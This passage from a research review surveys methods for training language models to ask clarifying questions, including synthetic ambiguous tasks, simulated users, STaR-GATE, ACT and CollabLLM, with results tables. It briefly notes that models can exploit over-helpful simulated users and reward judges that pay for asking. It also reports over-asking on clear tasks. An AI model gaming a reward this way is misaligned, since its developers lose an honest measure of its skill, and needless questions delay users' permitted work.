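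The last two rows come closer. Double-turn labels raised the share of queries on which the model asked from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. But the models did not become much better at spotting ambiguity. Llama 2's decisions to ask or answer matched the human labels of ambiguous and unambiguous queries 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a model that asked equally often at random. Zhang and colleagues point out that a question is wasted if the model can't use the reply, so the human labels are not a perfect standard. Another measure is whether the model answered directly when its direct answer was good enough, and on this Llama 2 scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for chance.

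The simulated user may explain some of the extra clarifying questions. Only about a tenth of the training queries had more than one recorded answer. On the rest, a clarifying question could be preferred only if the simulated user's reply helped the model find an answer it would otherwise have missed. Replies also helped on unambiguous queries in testing, where Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 when it always answered to 38.3 when it always asked and had double-turn labels. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help even when the request is clear. But the simulated user knew the target answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still give strong hints that a real person who wanted to know the answer could not have given.

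Other researchers also judge replies by their consequences. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating the next several turns of the conversation. *RLHS* (2025) delays the rating until the user has seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a product bought on the model's advice had the features they wanted.

A delayed rating works only if the user can tell whether the final answer is right. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people and six everyday decisions, in which clarifying questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel understood. So people do not dislike questions once they see what follows, which supports Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis. But the questions also led people to spend less time checking the answers and to accept more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a constraint the user had stated. Labels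 based on satisfaction could therefore reward a good question followed by a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each final answer with a known correct one, which most real requests don't have.

### Other possible causes

People who play the assistant don't necessarily ask more clarifying questions than models do. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled real conversations with ChatGPT models and Bing Chat, and found that the models clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, the rate for that person was also 2%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a low rate of clarification is not by itself a sign of bad training. They also note that even models without instruction training tend to carry out instructions, probably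 because their pretraining text contains so many how-to articles. If so, the tendency begins before models are trained on human preferences.

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, found that people guess too. They studied 100 conversations in which one Minecraft player described a structure and another built it. When a phrase such as "the previous one" could refer to more than one thing, builders almost never asked which was meant, and instead placed a block and waited for a correction. Guessing is reasonable when a partner is watching and a mistake takes seconds to undo, but a model that learns this habit from human conversation may also guess which folder to delete. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the language models in the study asked about such phrases more often than the builders did, and reasoning before replying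 made them ask more.

Su and Cardie also blame the reward for the gap they found between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. They tested ten models from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 period, and even the model that asked most often requested clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. They argue that raters reward answers, so models learn to hide their uncertainty, but they did not vary the training to test this. The models may also be worse at recognising ambiguity than they seem, because many of them called clear questions ambiguous too.

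Some open models are released with a saved copy from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared more directly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) did this for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, counting wrong answers given with high confidence. There were 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that preference training encourages guessing, since a model that is more confident in its guesses has less reason to ask. But the test didn't let the model ask a user anything, and the count had already roughly quadrupled during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

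### What open models reveal about commercial ones

All the training experiments here used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and companies do not publish the preference data behind their leading models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how annotation was set up. A company could largely avoid the labelling fault by telling raters to favour a question when the request is ambiguous. Arena-Hard, an automated test, gives a similar instruction to the language model it uses as judge: for an ambiguous prompt, "it is more helpful and appropriate to ask for clarifications" than to answer on assumptions (reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025).

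Some evidence also suggests that open recipes are a poor guide to current commercial training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Four open training recipes produced models that behaved like older commercial ones. Recent frontier models resisted leading questions better, which suggests that their training includes a step the open recipes lack. Commercial training may also differ from the open recipes in how it affects clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 asked them often in Pu and colleagues' tests, despite whatever preference training it received. The labelling fault plausibly explains why chatbots guessed so much in 2023 and 2024, but for the models of late 2026 it is a hypothesis that outsiders cannot check.

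## How are ambiguous instructions synthesized for supervised training?

If models learn to guess partly because all their training examples end with a completed task, an obvious remedy is to add examples where the right reply is a question, but few exist. HumanEvalComm, a set of programming problems that people edited by hand to require clarifying questions, is built on only 164 originals. Developers therefore create more examples by removing information from complete tasks. Because they know what they removed, they know what the model should ask.

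In an early study, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuning on ambiguous examples made models better at working out the intended task in new ambiguous cases, while fine-tuning on a control set of clear examples did not. However, those models had to infer the task from further examples and could not ask for clarification.

### One task from start to finish

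*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) uses a small function, incr_list, to explain what makes a programming task ambiguous. The same example can also show how the editing works. The clear version of the task is "Return list with elements incremented by 1." Given [1, 2, 3], the function should return [2, 3, 4], and a set of tests checks this.

The editor first replaces "1" with "a number", and deletes any worked example that would give the number away. Adding 1 and adding 2 now both fit the description, but only one of them passes the tests. (To make the task contradictory instead, the editor can keep "incremented by 1" and add an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 4, 5].)

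The editor then checks that the task is underspecified. This one may not be, because "increment" often means "add one", so a model might write the original function without asking and pass every test. To find out, the editor can have a model attempt the edited task 16 times. If 14 attempts add 1 and pass, the editor should drop the task or start again from a version where the number is 7, which a model is unlikely to guess.

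The edited task then needs a target question, such as "By what number should I increase each element?" A language model usually writes this question after seeing both the original and edited tasks. If it saw only the edited task, it might ask whether the list can be empty, which is reasonable but doesn't address the missing detail. The question also can't refer to the original, because the trained model will never see it. Some training sets also include the user's reply ("7") and the finished program.

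Finally, the clear version goes into the training set too, with the program as its target. Otherwise the model could do well in training by asking a question every time.

Supervised fine-tuning on these examples minimizes the usual loss:

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | p, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here p is the task, a is the target (a question or a program), and aₜ is its t-th token. The loss is low when the model gives each target token a high probability. It doesn't measure whether the question would get a useful answer, so the quality of the training depends heavily on the editing.

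### What to take out

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used GPT-4o to make 750 programming tasks ambiguous in three ways. Deleting the goal turns "Given a list of integers, return the sum of all even numbers" into "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." Deleting a premise keeps the goal but drops a condition, so a request for the shortest palindrome starting with a given string becomes a request for any palindrome that uses it. Blurring a term replaces an exact word with a loose one, such as "sort" with "organize". ClarEval is a test, but a developer could use the same edits to make training data.

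Three senior engineers reviewed the edited tasks, and about 12% had to be discarded or rewritten. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o solved 89% of the tasks with the missing details and 9% without them, so most of the edits removed something the tests depend on. Deleting the goal probably produces the least instructive training examples, because an instruction like "process them" is obviously incomplete. When a premise is deleted, the request still looks complete, and the model has to think about the solution to notice the gap.

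Masking a fact is a more mechanical edit. *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples* (Toles, Huang and Yu, 2025) does this with HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that come with the sentences needed to answer them. For example, one question is when the composer of "Persian Surgery Dervishes" was born. One sentence names the composer as Terry Riley, and another gives his date of birth. Removing the sentence with the date should make the question unanswerable, so the model has to ask for the missing fact. A second model replies with one of about 40 stored sentences, and a third tries to answer the trivia question with that sentence added.

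Only about 28% of the masked questions could be improved by any available reply. Sometimes another sentence contained the same information, the answering model had memorized it, or the masked sentence had never been necessary. Deleting something that a human annotator marked as needed therefore doesn't guarantee that a task becomes underspecified.

Toles and colleagues measure how much of the lost performance a question recovers:

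recovery = 100 × (score with reply − score without fact) ÷ (score with all facts − score without fact)

On 400 test questions, the score was 53.0 without the fact and 71.7 with it. Clarifying questions written by one of the researchers raised the score from 53.0 to 68.8, closing about 84% of the gap. GPT-4o's clarifying questions closed 46%.

With no example questions to train on, a small model, Llama 3 8B, generated its own. It made up to 40 attempts per task, and questions were kept only if the reply was the masked sentence. Training on these questions raised recovery on the full set of 7,404 from 27% to 37%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. Repeating the trivia question recovered 23%, only four points less than the untrained model. On the 400 test questions, the trained model obtained the masked sentence more often than GPT-4o did (189 times against 145) but improved the final answer less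 often (72 times against 80). It had learned to find the masked sentence, which was not always the information that would help. It also didn't have to decide whether to ask, because every task had something missing.

When a request leaves out many things, the order of the questions matters. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a profile of a film viewer. A language model sorts the profile from general to specific and writes a question for each item. The items are then removed one at a time, starting with the most specific, until none are left. In one profile, the viewer's limited interest in animated musicals is removed first, then the favourite directors, then the taste in humour. Each removal yields a training example whose input is the remaining profile and whose target is the question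 that would restore the removed item. In reverse order, the questions start with "What kind of movie genres do you like?" and become more specific.

After training on such examples, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model questioned a simulated viewer up to ten times and reconstructed the viewer's profile. The profile's overlap in wording with the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, both on a 0-to-1 scale. The simulated viewer had been trained on questions from the same source, which may have helped, but the gain also appeared with an untrained simulator. Montazeralghaem and colleagues did not test whether the profiles led to better film recommendations, and their examples include no profile complete enough for the model to stop asking.

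Maths problems make the check easier because each has a single correct answer. In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model marks every key quantity in a school maths problem, a program removes one at random, and the model smooths the wording. In one edited problem, the solver must find the cost of 16 glasses when every second glass is sold at 60% of the price, but the price is missing. If the user replies that a glass costs $5, the answer is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. Wang and colleagues use separate steps because a model that edits a whole problem at once tends to make the same kind of edit each time.

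The GSM-MC test consists of 1,368 problems with missing information, selected by having DeepSeek-V3 attempt each candidate 16 times with a simulated user to answer its questions. Problems that the model answered immediately in more than 12 attempts were removed on the assumption that they were still solvable. Problems that it solved after asking in more than 12 attempts were removed because the gap was too obvious, as in "a box contains some red balls". Those it never solved were removed because the gap was probably too hard to ask about. A second version, GSM-MCE, adds irrelevant details to make the gap harder to spot. As described, the first filter may discard some of the problems where models most need to learn to ask, because a model that answers immediately may be guessing. Counting only correct immediate answers would be safer.

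### Who decides what is ambiguous?

In all these methods, the editor's deletion determines the label. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative called APA, in which the label depends on whether the input is ambiguous to the model itself. For example, a model can detect the ambiguity in a question about "the national championship" only if it has information about more than one championship, such as those in tennis and golf.

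APA begins by having the model answer factual questions. The ones it gets right become the clear examples. For each of the others, the model rewrites the question with more detail, and a program compares its uncertainty about the two wordings:

information gain = H(original question) − H(rewritten question)

H is the average entropy per token, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. A question counts as ambiguous if the gain is above 0.1, regardless of its human label. For example, the model expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition, and the target reply became a question about which edition the user meant. The training set has equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions.

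Llama 2 7B trained on 3,088 examples chosen in this way detected ambiguity better than the same model trained on all 10,036 examples with human labels. Its F1 score was 1.7 to 5.0 points higher on each of five test sets from outside the training data. Of the training methods Kim and colleagues compared, APA also caused the fewest needless requests on questions the model had previously answered correctly.

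Still, there are reasons not to use the method for agents. One version of APA used stock replies such as "Please clarify your question", and it often scored higher than the version with specific requests, so the F1 score measures whether the model requests clarification more than whether the request is useful. The gain is also calculated from the question's wording, and extra detail can make a sentence more predictable even when nothing was ambiguous. Most importantly, a model with information about only one championship is trained to answer confidently, and a user who meant another one gets the wrong answer. For factual questions, it may be unrealistic to expect more from that model. But the number missing from incr_list is unavailable to every model, so the editor's label is better there.

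### Clarify-aware tuning of code models

Wu and colleagues applied this method on a larger scale to build ClarifyCoder. They had Google's Gemini write an ambiguous, an incomplete and an inconsistent version of each of the 10,000 programming problems in the APPS collection, along with clarifying questions. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 29,896 examples.

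Their check that the edits introduced ambiguity was weak. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, and took the result of 26.1 for the edited problems and 17.6 for the clarifying questions as confirmation. But problems and questions are different kinds of text, so they should have compared the edited problems with the originals.

They tested the model on HumanEvalComm, which is based on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, after rewording some problems whose original edits were too slight to prompt a question. If the model asked a question, it received an answer and then wrote its program. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response was a question and whether it was a good one. On a sample of 100 responses, the rates from its judgments were within 12 percentage points of those from two researchers' judgments. In the table,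 "solved" means the program passed every test.

| Model | Asked | Asked a good question | Solved, edited problems | Solved, clear problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 4.4% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat 7B | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 24.1% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| ClarifyCoder | 57.4% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 73.0% |
| ClarifyCoder, loss on the question only | 63.6% | 51.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |

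Unlike the ordinary version of ClarifyCoder, which also learned to reproduce the text of the problem, the version in the last row learned to produce only the question. It asked questions more than two and a half times as often as DeepSeek Coder, but only about 82% of them were good, compared with 88% of DeepSeek Coder's. Prompts with worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step produced fewer questions than the training did.

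Wu and colleagues conclude that the training preserves coding ability, but this holds only for the clear problems. On the edited problems, where asking was supposed to help, ClarifyCoder asked most often but solved 29%, while DeepSeek Coder solved 42%. The loss was largest on ambiguous problems (from 48% to 24%) and inconsistent ones (from 67% to 36%). On incomplete problems both models solved 32%, although ClarifyCoder asked on 76% of them and DeepSeek Coder on 51%.

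A likely cause is that the training examples end with the question, so the model may not have learned how to use the reply to write the program. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

ClarifyCoder also casts some doubt on the advice to mix in clear tasks. Its model, trained only on problems that called for a question, asked on 57% of the edited problems. When such problems made up only 20% of the training data, the model asked on 43%. But every edited problem had a gap, as in HiL-Bench, so this test could not show whether clear examples prevent needless questions. The best evidence on over-asking is indirect. The model solved 73% of the clear problems, so it asked on at most 27% of them. This suggests restraint only if the prompt on those problems also allowed it to ask.

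### Supervised results on GSM-MC

Wang and colleagues trained on whole conversations, with the question, the simulated user's reply and the solution. The loss has a term for the question and another for the solution:

loss = −log P(question | problem) − log P(solution | problem, question, reply)

Qwen3-8B rarely asked for missing information reliably on its own, so the prompts used to collect these conversations stated that information was missing and that the model should ask for it. The training data combines the conversations that reached the right answer with solved examples of the original problems. The table gives results before and after one pass through this data. Its clear problems come from the standard GSM8K test. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or reply directly.

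| Model | Clear: asked | Clear: correct | GSM-MC: asked | GSM-MC: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct | 0% → 6.9% | 78.0% → 78.3% | 1.8% → 77.7% | 1.0% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 0% → 0.7% | 87.8% → 86.1% | 0.7% → 70.5% | 0.2% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 0.7% → 1.7% | 92.2% → 91.7% | 76.1% → 91.2% | 55.6% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.1% → 0.3% | 94.6% → 95.6% | 57.8% → 75.2% | 44.9% → 57.4% |
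| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% → 30.9% | 64.1% → 48.6% | 0.4% → 86.8% | 0.2% → 31.9% |

Unlike ClarifyCoder, these models solved more of the edited problems after training, which fits the idea that training examples should continue past the clarifying question. The small Qwen3 model went from almost never asking to asking on most problems with missing information, and it rarely asked on clear ones. But the models learned to ask faster than they learned to ask for the right information and use it. When the small Qwen3 model replied directly, it asked on 78% of GSM-MC problems and got only 39% right. On GSM-MCE, which includes distracting details, it asked on 69% and got 17% right.

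The Llama model asked questions on nearly a third of the clear problems, and its accuracy on them fell by 15 points. Its training data included clear problems, so including them is evidently not enough to prevent over-asking in every model. Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage added a bonus for asking when something was missing and a penalty for asking when nothing was. This cut the rate of asking on clear problems to 12.6% and raised accuracy on GSM-MC to 74.5%.

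When Wang and colleagues replaced the filtered examples with an equal number of unfiltered ones, the small Qwen3 model's accuracy on GSM-MC fell from 44% to 27% with reasoning and from 39% to 35% without it.

### Learning the edit instead of the gap

Editing can leave traces in the text, and a model may learn to recognize those instead of noticing that something is missing. Li and colleagues suggested vague phrases to GPT-4o, such as "process the data" and "handle the input". After training on thousands of such tasks, a model might ask a clarifying question whenever it sees "process" and miss a gap in a more precise sentence. In Wang and colleagues' training set, a language model reworded the problems with gaps but not the clear ones, so style alone could reveal which problems had gaps. A simple safeguard would be to have the same model reword the clear problems too.

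Some evidence suggests that these models learned more than to recognize a machine's phrasing. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MIP-MATH, a set of harder problems from which people had removed a premise. Supervised training raised its accuracy from 21% to 42% when it replied directly, and from 17% to 27% with reasoning. A model that reacted only to a machine's phrasing should not have improved on human edits. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 problems. The experiment also did not include clear problems of the same difficulty, so part of the gain could come from the model becoming more likely to ask questions about any problem.

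Edited tasks that remain solvable cause a different problem, because they teach the model to ask when it could have gone ahead. In Wu and colleagues' test, CodeQwen1.5 never asked a question, yet it solved 68% of the inconsistent problems and about 47% of the ambiguous and incomplete ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the original HumanEval problems during training. Many of the edits may also have left the sensible reading obvious. Either way, the model didn't need to ask about roughly half of the problems that were supposed to require a question. Their training data came from similar edits, with no solver to filter out problems that were still solvable.

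It is also uncertain whether synthetic gaps resemble the ones people ask about. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their edited tasks sounded compared with real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the averages were close, at 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5. These ratings show that the wording is plausible, but not that real users leave out the same information or that a colleague would ask about it.

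The conversations in Madge and colleagues' Minecraft study contain 182 clarifying questions, but the builders rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. Most of the questions were about the task itself, such as a property the instruction had left out. When told to add two blocks on either side of another, one builder asked, "what color blocks?" The builders never asked about 16 phrases that could refer to more than one place or object, while Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times. The comparison is small, one person judged the relevance, and the models' instructions required them to ask whenever something might be unclear.

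Deleting the number from incr_list is therefore closer to what people ask about than changing "sort" to "organize". Most programs written from the vaguer wording fail Li and colleagues' tests, but each test accepts only one exact output, and a person might be happy with several. None of these training sets teaches models to do part of the work and then ask "like that?", as the builders did. The builders' conversations contain more of these requests for confirmation (218) than clarifying questions, and the models Madge and colleagues tested did not make them.

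## How can a model learn to ask by talking to a simulated user?

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target question for each task, and the model gets no credit for a different question that would have worked better. A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. The model being trained can ask it its own questions, read the replies and finish the task. Developers then score the conversation and train the model to produce more conversations like those that scored well.

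The simulated user usually has information that the model being trained can't see. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) turn a detailed description of an image into a short request by leaving out some details. The model questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own version of the description. Its reward is the share of the omitted details that this version contains, so recovering three out of four equally important details earns 0.75.

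### What the simulated user may reveal

A simulator that reveals too much fails to teach the agent to ask precise questions. Suppose it plays the user who wants the 2023 folder deleted, and the agent asks, "Can you tell me more?" If the simulator replies, "I mean the 2023 folder, not the archive," the vague question earns the same reward as a precise one. The same question would work on every other task, so the agent never has to figure out what information is missing. Deng and colleagues warn that a model will exploit an over-helpful simulator in this way. They replaced the relaxed simulator in an existing test with a strict one that reveals task details only in response to a specific and relevant question.

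The simulator in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* follows more detailed rules. It reveals a hidden item only when a question matches that item precisely, and it reveals each item only once. For example, "Any requirements for your meal?" gets one matching item, even if the question comes close to several others. When nothing matches, the simulator deflects without hinting at what is hidden.

The rules also depend on the task. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulator for maths problems has the correct answer and may point out a wrong step but not hint at the answer. For coding, it has the full specification and answers the assistant's questions without pasting the specification's text or writing code.

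All these rules are instructions to a language model, which may not follow them, so withholding the answer from the simulator is safer where the task allows it. Strict rules also make the simulated user unusual, since real people often volunteer information. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) observes that earlier work on training with simulated users varied the algorithm, the reward or the task.

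### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this training, took 550 everyday requests from a public collection, such as "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?", and had GPT-4 invent 110 people who might make them. One is Zara, an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes, who learned to sail as a child in Croatia. GPT-4 then wrote a reference answer to each request for each person, using that person's description. For Zara, it wrote that her interview would probably be online because she lives so remotely, and suggested a calming routine, since sailing calms her.

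The researchers kept 50 requests and 10 people for testing and divided the rest into two halves, each with 250 requests and 50 people.

Mistral 7B, the model that learns to ask, sees Zara's name and request but not her description. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, plays Zara. It has her description but not the reference answer, so it can't leak that answer. It must reply in fewer than three sentences and must not answer the original request. The two models hold ten conversations for each pair of person and request, and Mistral 7B asks up to three questions in each.

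The conversation to keep is the one that makes the reference answer most likely:

best conversation = the *s* with the highest log P₀(g | t, s)

Here *t* is the request, *s* is a conversation, *g* is the reference answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original Mistral model gives to that answer. If Zara has mentioned the Andes, a sentence about an online interview is more probable, which raises the probability of the reference answer. If the model has learned only that she is a scientist, that sentence remains improbable. The other nine conversations are not used.

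Next, the model writes its own answer to Zara's request, based on the best conversation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the original Mistral to reproduce the questions and this answer, but not Zara's replies. The newly trained model then holds ten conversations for each pairing in the other half of the data. Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds, each time fine-tuning the original model instead of the latest version.

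### Why the model also trains on its answers

When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on the questions, it lost the ability to answer. In one example, a user named Zara had described her background and the model should have given advice, but it asked how she planned to highlight her research experience and bring sailing into the interview. This version did worse against the original model over successive rounds.

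Training on GPT-4's reference answers caused a different problem. GPT-4 had read the whole description of Zara, so its answers contained facts that she never mentioned in the conversation. A model that imitates them learns to state things nobody has told it. One model trained this way advised Zara to practise her interview answers with "your pet python, Nimbus", although she has no python. Its results against the original model got worse at first and then settled at about even. Training on the model's own answers, which are less polished, teaches it to work from what the user has said.

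### Better questions or better answers?

The full method did much better. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. Both models had asked questions before answering, and GPT-4 read each person's description before choosing.

This advantage shrank when a different model played the user. It was 65% with Mistral 7B and peaked at 62% with Gemma 7B. Writing the reference answers may not require a stronger model. When Llama 3 8B took all three roles, it beat its original version 65% of the time after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 wrote the reference answers.

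Better questions explain only part of the 72%. Andukuri and colleagues also had the original model answer on the basis of the trained model's conversations. These answers won at most 57% of the time, and after three rounds they won only 50%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning to use the replies. (The original model had no practice at this, so the test may undervalue the new questions.)

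GPT-4 also judged which answer better suited the person's background. This standard favours an answer that mentions Zara's sailing, whether or not the mention helps her get the job. The reference answers have the same bias, so the training rewards questions about hobbies.

STaR-GATE doesn't teach a model when to ask, because its prompt tells the model always to ask and never to answer. The prompt also threatens a $2,000 charge for disobeying. Later methods address this by penalizing each question or, like the next one, by training the model to choose between asking and answering.

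### ACT

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to choose between asking and answering. Its method, ACT, needs existing conversations labeled with the right choice at each point. In one conversation about a table from a company's accounts, the user asks for the total liabilities of a business called IMFT. The table shows $909 for 2019 and $1,305 for 2018, so the assistant should ask which year the user means.

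Gemini Ultra writes a reply that makes the opposite choice, here a direct answer. This becomes the rejected reply, and the clarifying question from the dataset becomes the preferred one.

During training, the model also writes its own reply, which Gemini classifies as a question or an answer. If the model chose wrongly between the two, its reply becomes the rejected one in the preference pair. If it was right to ask a question, Gemini plays the user and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer. The whole conversation is then preferred if the answer is correct and rejected if it is wrong. So the model learns to avoid questions that lead to wrong answers, even when asking was the right choice.

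Each pair then goes into the usual loss for DPO:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(w) ÷ P₀(w)) − log(P(l) ÷ P₀(l))])

P(w) and P(l) are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and P₀ denotes the same probabilities before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. A rejected reply that the model would rarely write is too easy an example, which may be why using the model's own replies helps.

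Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral already trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the two datasets in which Shaikh and colleagues found few questions. The table shows the results of training it on 50 conversations from PACIFIC, the collection of questions about company accounts. All three columns of scores are F1 scores out of 100. The first measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering, and the other two compare its final answers with the correct ones.

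| Training | Ask or answer | All final answers | Final answers after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, stronger model's replies over a weaker model's | 59.4 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| DPO, asking against answering | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| The same, plus the model's own replies | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with simulated conversations | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

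Most of the improvement in choosing when to ask came before Chen and colleagues added the simulated user. The simulation mainly improved the answers that followed a question, raising their score by seven points. Comparing models on this score is a little unfair because it covers only the cases where each model asked, and some models may have asked in easier cases.

Across all the final answers, ACT beat supervised fine-tuning by less than a point. Only 16% of the questions are ambiguous (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*), so handling them better can't raise the overall score much.

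More training data also reduced ACT's advantage. On AmbigSQL, a set of database requests, ACT produced the right result 43.6% of the time after training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% for supervised fine-tuning. With 250 conversations, the scores were 52.3% and 51.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%. ACT looks most useful to developers with few labelled conversations.

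AmbigSQL has two weaknesses as a test of asking clarifying questions. First, Gemini rewrote only the ambiguous requests, so the assistant may have recognised them by their style, as in Wang and colleagues' maths problems. After 250 conversations, both methods chose correctly between asking and answering at least 99.8% of the time. Second, the simulated user sees the target database command and replies by restating the whole request clearly, so even a poor question can get the assistant everything it needs. In one example, the user wants the county of a particular university campus, the assistant asks whether they want a list of every county, and the reply names the campus.

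### CollabLLM

ACT judges a conversation by its final answer, so it needs tasks that have a correct one. *CollabLLM* describes a reward that also works for open-ended tasks, such as writing an article. It gives each reply the average score of several ways the conversation might continue:

reward for a reply = average of R over the simulated continuations

R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

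The task score might record whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalizes long conversations by up to one point, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1. To save computation, the method simulates only the next two turns, three times for each reply.

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, and λ is 0.0005. One reply is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user didn't request. One of its three continuations ends with working code, their average length is 1,600 tokens, and the interactivity score is 0.3. The reply's reward is 0.33 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.17. Another reply asks which word-splitting tool to use. Two of its three continuations end with working code, their average length is 1,200 tokens, and the interactivity score is 0.7. This reply's reward is 0.67 −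 0.60 + 0.70 = 0.77.

In this invented example, the interactivity score contributes more to the difference than the working code does. The judge is instructed to give a high score to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the model receives part of the reward just for asking questions.

To create training data, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn, and GPT-4o mini played the user. Llama 3.1 8B was trained either to imitate the replies with the highest rewards or, using DPO, to prefer them to the replies with the lowest. It then trained further on its own replies. The table compares the final DPO version with the original model, and with the original model given a prompt that encourages questions.

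| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | After CollabLLM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, articles | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

*CollabLLM* reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model on the tasks. The absolute gains are between two and four percentage points. For maths, a four-point gain on 200 problems means solving 33 instead of 25. The interactivity scores rose much more, but the model was trained on a reward that included interactivity. The article scores also depend on a simulated user who can see the target article, and the only safeguard against copying is an instruction not to. Any phrase the simulated user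 copies anyway can raise the similarity score.

After training on coding conversations, the model also asked more clarifying questions on a different task. In Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% before training. But it also did so on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If 22% of the questions are ambiguous, as Li, Wu and Meng report for this dataset, about two thirds of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

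The results were more encouraging in a study with 201 online workers, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people using the prompted model, so training worked better than just telling the model to ask questions. Of CollabLLM's users, 57% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% for the untrained model. One CollabLLM user complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

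The study's design made questions especially useful. Participants first wrote notes about their ideas, but were told not to paste all the notes into the chat at once. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant. Someone who pastes in everything they know would probably gain less from an assistant that asks questions.

### What the training costs

The three methods use the simulated conversations differently, which affects how many they need.

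| Method | What the model learns from | Simulation needed |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | The best of ten conversations | 125,000 conversations per round |
| ACT | Pairs of preferred and rejected replies | One continuation for each question the model rightly asks |
| CollabLLM | A reward for each reply | Three continuations of up to two turns for every candidate reply |

STaR-GATE simulates ten conversations for each pairing of 250 requests with 50 people, or 125,000 in total. That is a large number, but all of the conversations can run before fine-tuning starts, and scoring one only requires computing the probability of an existing answer. CollabLLM's coding data has 2,627 turns, with at least two candidate replies per turn and three continuations per reply, so it needed more than 15,000 continuations. It needs more when the model trains on its own replies.

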